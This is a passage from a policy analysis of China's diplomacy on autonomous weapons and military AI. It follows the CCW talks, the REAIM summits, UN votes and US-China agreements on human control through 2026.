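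The duties China proposes for acceptable weapons would constrain armies much more than its proposed ban if they became treaty law. Taken literally, the requirement that weapons be "always under human control" would stop states from fielding a munition that keeps operating after jamming, which the ban does not cover. States would also have to restrain their research and development, reduce risks, and give developers and users systematic training.

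But China wants a legal instrument only for the unacceptable class of autonomous weapons. For the rest, countries would choose their own measures "based on their own national situation" and share their experience through case studies and workshops. China also suggests writing ethical norms first, since the technology is changing quickly. The objection therefore still applies, because China would legally ban only weapons that hardly anyone wants and would trust each government to apply the more useful duties to itself.

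### "When the conditions are mature"

The expert group's 2023 mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and its Dutch chair began drafting these elements in 2024. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

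At the United Nations in New York in October 2025, the Chinese delegation supported negotiating a legally binding instrument only "when the conditions are mature" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). It said states should first agree on how to characterise the weapons and what the rules should cover.

This is less of a retreat from 2016 than it seems, because China wanted definitions first then too. It has since added the condition that circumstances be mature, but set no date or test for maturity. In a consensus body, any member that dislikes a definition can keep that condition from being met. China also calls the CCW the most appropriate forum, which is reasonable because the major military powers belong to it and a treaty without them would miss many of the weapons that matter. But the choice also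 means that China would join a binding treaty only if the United States and Russia agreed to one.

China's next paper, *Working paper* (2025), dated 27 November, was more cautious still. It does not mention a binding instrument or the five traits. It deals mostly with landmine clearance and the CCW in general, and in it China asks the expert group to continue its discussions and make "substantive progress as soon as possible". It cites the 2021 position paper but not the 2022 proposal. The paper is short, covers a broader subject and came only a month after the October statement, so it does not show a change of policy, but China evidently did not think its proposed ban worth repeating.

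The Defence Ministry has used stronger language. In March 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that humans must keep primacy in military AI and criticised "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Taken literally, this would rule out the loitering munition even with its recall link, because the software selects whom to attack. But Jiang was answering a question about the American military's use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. He announced no new limit on the PLA, and China has not changed its Geneva proposal to match his remarks.

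In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, who heads the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, presented four principles for military AI to the United Nations: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) also reports that Sun opposed "absolute military superiority", a phrase Li had used five years earlier.

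China's votes in New York fit this caution. The General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities every year since 2023. On 6 November 2025, about a week after the statement in favour of an eventual treaty, China abstained when the Assembly's disarmament committee (the First Committee) voted on a resolution urging the expert group to complete its elements. Mako reports that 156 states voted for the resolution and that the United States and Russia voted against it. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records that the full Assembly then adopted it by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

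The committee voted again on 29 October 2026, this time backing a call for the CCW to "advance to negotiations" by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). So China did not vote against negotiations, though that alone does not show whether it supported them. An abstention suits a government that says it speaks for developing countries, because it avoids both opposing most of them and promising anything.

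### The 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what the expert group should do next. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the group to negotiate a protocol within a year, with 25 days of meetings in 2027, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a slower timetable to produce a draft protocol by 2028, and a clear majority backed it early in the week.

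The wording then weakened, mostly in closed meetings. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold traces the changes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on the last night, delegates considered a text that still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by 3:30 both had been removed.

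Under its final mandate, the expert group has until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Members left the instrument's legal status undecided. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described the result as a "significant achievement" but also as a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

China is barely mentioned in the published accounts. Løvold and the ABC News story focus on Russia and the United States, and neither quotes a Chinese delegate. The only specific claim about China is in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. It lists China, along with Iran and the European and NATO countries, among states that "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol". But it also names Britain, France and Germany among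 the countries that resisted a binding law, so China's inclusion does not show that it would have accepted one.

China's own record therefore ends before the conference. The closest written statement is the November 2025 working paper, in which China promised to support preparations for the conference and asked members to use the conference to "decide on the way forward", but did not commit itself to a protocol. The conference adopted something close to what China had been asking for, with more work in the CCW by consensus and the question of binding law put off. Russia's objections produced that result, so China never had to show whether it would have accepted the word "negotiate".

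## How has China responded to other countries' rules and to talks with the United States?

The Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons, but armed forces also use AI to sort intelligence, propose targets and plan supplies. In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea, both American allies, began the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits to discuss this wider range of uses. Each summit ended with a non-binding text that governments could endorse. China endorsed the first text but declined to endorse the next two.

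### Three summits, one endorsement

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) met in The Hague in February 2023. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that 57 states endorsed the summit's Call to Action, including China, the United States and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

The text that REAIM (2023) published required very little of states, which mostly "recognise", "note" or "see a need". They promise to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions, and they invite each other to write national strategies. They also acknowledge that a country which adopts AI too slowly may suffer a military disadvantage. The text does not mention nuclear weapons or require governments to report their activities. China could sign without changing anything,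 which is probably enough to explain why it did.

Delegates from 96 countries attended the second REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, and 61 states, including the United States, backed its Blueprint for Action, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. China and about thirty others declined. In the Blueprint (REAIM, 2024), states single out AI-enabled weapons and software that supports combat decisions as needing particular attention. They encourage legal reviews and confidence-building measures, and call for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human control over the use of force. They consider it especially crucial to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons.

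China gave no reason for declining. A Chinese television reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about the summit the day after it closed. She replied that China had sent a delegation and set out its principles, including prudence, "AI for good" and multilateralism, and that other parties had received them well. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), contains nothing about the Blueprint.

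The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its Pathways to Action at the summit, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The number had risen to 40 by late February, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. China and the United States both declined. As RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes, it was the first REAIM text that neither of them supported.

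This text is the most practical of the three. In the version published by REAIM (2026), states invite each other to assess risks before fielding a system, keep audit trails, report incidents, and appoint an official to coordinate responsible use. They would also share their methods for legal reviews, though only "where consistent with national security". The text no longer includes the nuclear clause. An expert commission attached to the summits had recommended a binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use, but states did not adopt the recommendation.

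| Summit | States endorsing | China | United States | Nuclear clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | 61 | No | Yes | Human control over informing and executing decisions |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No | None |

Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation to A Coruña. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, he called for weapons to stay under human control and for countries to give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage". He said China would continue to intelligentize its armed forces but would not enter an AI arms race, and would keep its policies transparent. Policy transparency is among the main requests in the Pathways to Action, so his statement does not explain why China declined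 to endorse it.

### Why did China stop signing?

Chinese officials say that rules should come from the United Nations, where every state has a seat. This preference seems sincere, but it does not explain why China joined the 2023 summit's text and not the later ones, since the 2023 summit was also held outside the UN. The later summits did not compete with the UN's work either. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored General Assembly resolutions on the same subject, which RSIS describes as complementary, and the A Coruña text cites them.

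Another explanation is that China objects to rules that the United States and its allies wrote. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Fox News (2024) that China is always wary of agreements it did not help design. Jin Liang of the state-run Beijing Daily, whose article Geopolitechs summarises, argues that the REAIM framework could entrench Western technological dominance and limit developing countries' freedom.

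But the organisers were American allies in 2023 too. By the Seoul summit, China had its own text, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Mao cited in her answer. The Blueprint also acknowledged the US political declaration by name. These differences could plausibly explain why China changed its mind in 2024, but they explain less well why it stayed out in 2026, when the United States did too and the text no longer mentioned the declaration. The 2026 endorsers also included Pakistan, Kenya, Ghana and Senegal, which makes it harder to describe the text as exclusively Western.

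China's reluctance to be bound fits the sequence better. The texts have no legal force, but they create expectations that critics can later cite against signatories, and China signed only the one that created almost none. Other governments were also reluctant. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the A Coruña process, told Reuters that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Jin is fairly open about the motive, writing that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs to keep room to develop and deploy it independently.

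Jin also complains that the declaration is vague and has little practical force. This is hard to reconcile with his other argument, since a text that constrains nobody cannot threaten China's freedom of action. It is also a strange objection to the 2026 text, because the text China did endorse was vaguer.

The most likely explanation is that China avoids specific commitments, and does so more readily when others draft the text. Avoiding commitments does not fully explain why China did not endorse the A Coruña text, because the text required so little. A government could have endorsed it, cited national security to refuse awkward requests for information, and still received credit for endorsing it.

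The United States' refusal to endorse made it easier for China to refuse too. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma": they want responsible limits but don't want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do. Once the United States had declined, a Chinese endorsement would have been the one-sided restraint that strategists in both countries warn against. Jin attributes Washington's decision to a wish to protect its lead and its freedom to deploy, and he explains Beijing's decision in much the same way.

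### The American declaration

In 2023, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which is also non-binding. Under the declaration, states should use military AI responsibly and in line with international law, with safeguards against unintended bias, accidents and escalation, according to Qi Haotian's contribution to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military* reports that South Korean officials said the Blueprint covered many of the same points.

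China has not endorsed the American principles, and their content is unlikely to be the main reason. Qi finds China's own positions "not fundamentally at odds, in spirit" with them, which seems right, since China's 2021 position paper also asks for training, accountability and respect for humanitarian law. Authorship probably matters more here than it did with REAIM, because joining would mean endorsing a standard that Washington drafted while Beijing was promoting its own. Jin accuses the United States of preferring "small-circle" rules made with its allies.

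The declaration has since become less prominent. States included it among the initiatives they acknowledged in Seoul, but omitted it at A Coruña, where they listed the UN resolutions, the CCW expert group and the expert commission's report. In June 2026, Qi still cited it, along with a Pentagon directive, as an example of American restraint. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it governs the American armed forces regardless of what happens to the declaration.

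### At the General Assembly

If China objected mainly to the venue, it should be more forthcoming at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted resolutions on AI in the military domain in 2024 (79/239) and 2025 (80/58). RSIS reports that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both, but does not say how China voted.

A third resolution, 80/23 of 2025, dealt with the risks of combining AI and nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state, including China, voted against it or abstained. RSIS thinks these states do not want anyone to set conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. China's preference for the UN therefore has limits, which other nuclear powers share.

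Resolution 80/58 also called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, which opened in June 2026. On 15 June, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, said weapons should remain under human control at all times, and asked for a consensus-based framework in which every country takes part, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). The published summary includes no proposal for a treaty, a ban or a reporting requirement. Consensus would let any one state block the framework, as it does in the CCW.

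Chinese specialists did discuss harder questions afterwards. On 1 July Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, briefed a seminar at Tsinghua University in Beijing on the exchanges. The guests included Shang Shimin, who spoke at the forum two months later, and other experts from the PLA's Academy of Military Science. CISS (2026), the university's security centre, reports that they debated whether legal reviews apply to autonomous weapons and how to understand "meaningful human control", a phrase Chinese diplomats had rejected as vague ten years earlier.

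### From Woodside to Lima

China has gone somewhat further in talks with the United States alone than in larger groups, mostly on nuclear weapons. Xi and President Joe Biden discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes Xi and his foreign minister as apparently serious about setting up a channel between the two capitals for AI emergencies. Xi and Biden authorised official talks.

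Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended said that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, and that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also say the meeting stalled, and recommend that both countries pair senior officials with technical experts next time.

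After the Geneva talks, China and the United States went more than two years without official talks on AI, which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua finds remarkable for the two leading AI powers (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, writes that Geneva made AI a standing item in dialogue between the two governments, but the gap that followed does not support this. Unofficial contact has been steadier, and Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held fourteen rounds of Track 2 talks on AI and security since 2019.

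The one clear result of the talks came in November 2024, when Xi and Biden met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined the Blueprint and its nuclear clause. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* noted at the time that, according to the White House, China had already refused a commitment on limits. The Lima agreement was therefore a real change, and both governments reported it in much the same terms.

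The Lima statement covers only the nuclear decision itself. It is narrower than the clause China had turned down in Seoul, which also covered actions critical to "informing" and "executing" that decision.

Suppose an early-warning system uses AI to interpret satellite data and reports incoming missiles. A second program ranks the possible responses. The president has perhaps ten minutes, cannot check either program's reasoning, and orders the top-ranked response. This satisfies the Lima statement because a human made the decision. The Seoul wording would also have required a person to have control over the warning and the advice, at least where they were critical to the choice.

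Qi sees the same difficulty. He writes that militaries embed AI at many points in systems that people and machines run together, so its role at this level is not simply a matter of "controlling the button". Chinese military scholars' work on shortened decision times shows that they worry about these points. But Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and suggests that the two sides go through nuclear systems step by step to find red lines both can accept.

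The statement also has no provision for verification, so neither government has to show the other how its warning or command systems work. Sun expects little transparency about these systems soon. He would rather take the principle to the UN and ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt it.

Chinese writers often restate the agreement more broadly than the leaders made it. Sun describes it as keeping nuclear weapons "always under human control", which could also cover launchers, warning and communications. Wang (2026) stays closer to the original in *Could military AI use be on the agenda*, a South China Morning Post report, and writes that only humans should decide whether to use the weapons. The broad version would be a much larger commitment, which neither government has made.

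### Three leaders' meetings in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Reports differ on which meeting produced the AI dialogue, but the leaders agreed to it in Beijing in May. China publicised the agreement at once. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the leaders had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed on talks between their governments. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI.

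The United States and China spent the summer preparing for talks on AI safety. In early September, two sources told Reuters that the talks were planned for the middle of the month and that the US Treasury Secretary would lead them (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). They would be the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. The Treasury Secretary's role suggests that the talks would cover more than weapons.

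The incident channel dates from Xi's state visit to the United States later that month. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Washington announced the dialogue and the channel together. This is probably why some accounts date both to September.

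In a separate, military part of the September agreement, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The short report does not connect the memorandum with AI, although the memorandum could help in a crisis caused by AI.

In June, Qi had proposed using an AI channel only to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, not to settle a crisis or assign blame. If a naval drone turned towards the other side's ship, for example, its owner could quickly report when the fault began, what it affected, whether someone might have spoofed the signals, and what operators were doing to contain it. The other side would still have to decide whether to believe the report, but could check it against its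 own sensors.

The November meeting, held in Shenzhen on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit, produced the largest claim of agreement but the least written documentation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's Asian trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

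Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Chinese diplomats have used nearly the same words about weapons since 2021, so Beijing could publish them without making a new commitment.

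Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since leaders do agree on things that their officials never write down, but his wording leaves the agreement's scope unclear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that selects and attacks a single truck would need human involvement under the first version but might not under the second, because attacking one truck is probably not a major action. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), and China has not publicly confirmed either version.
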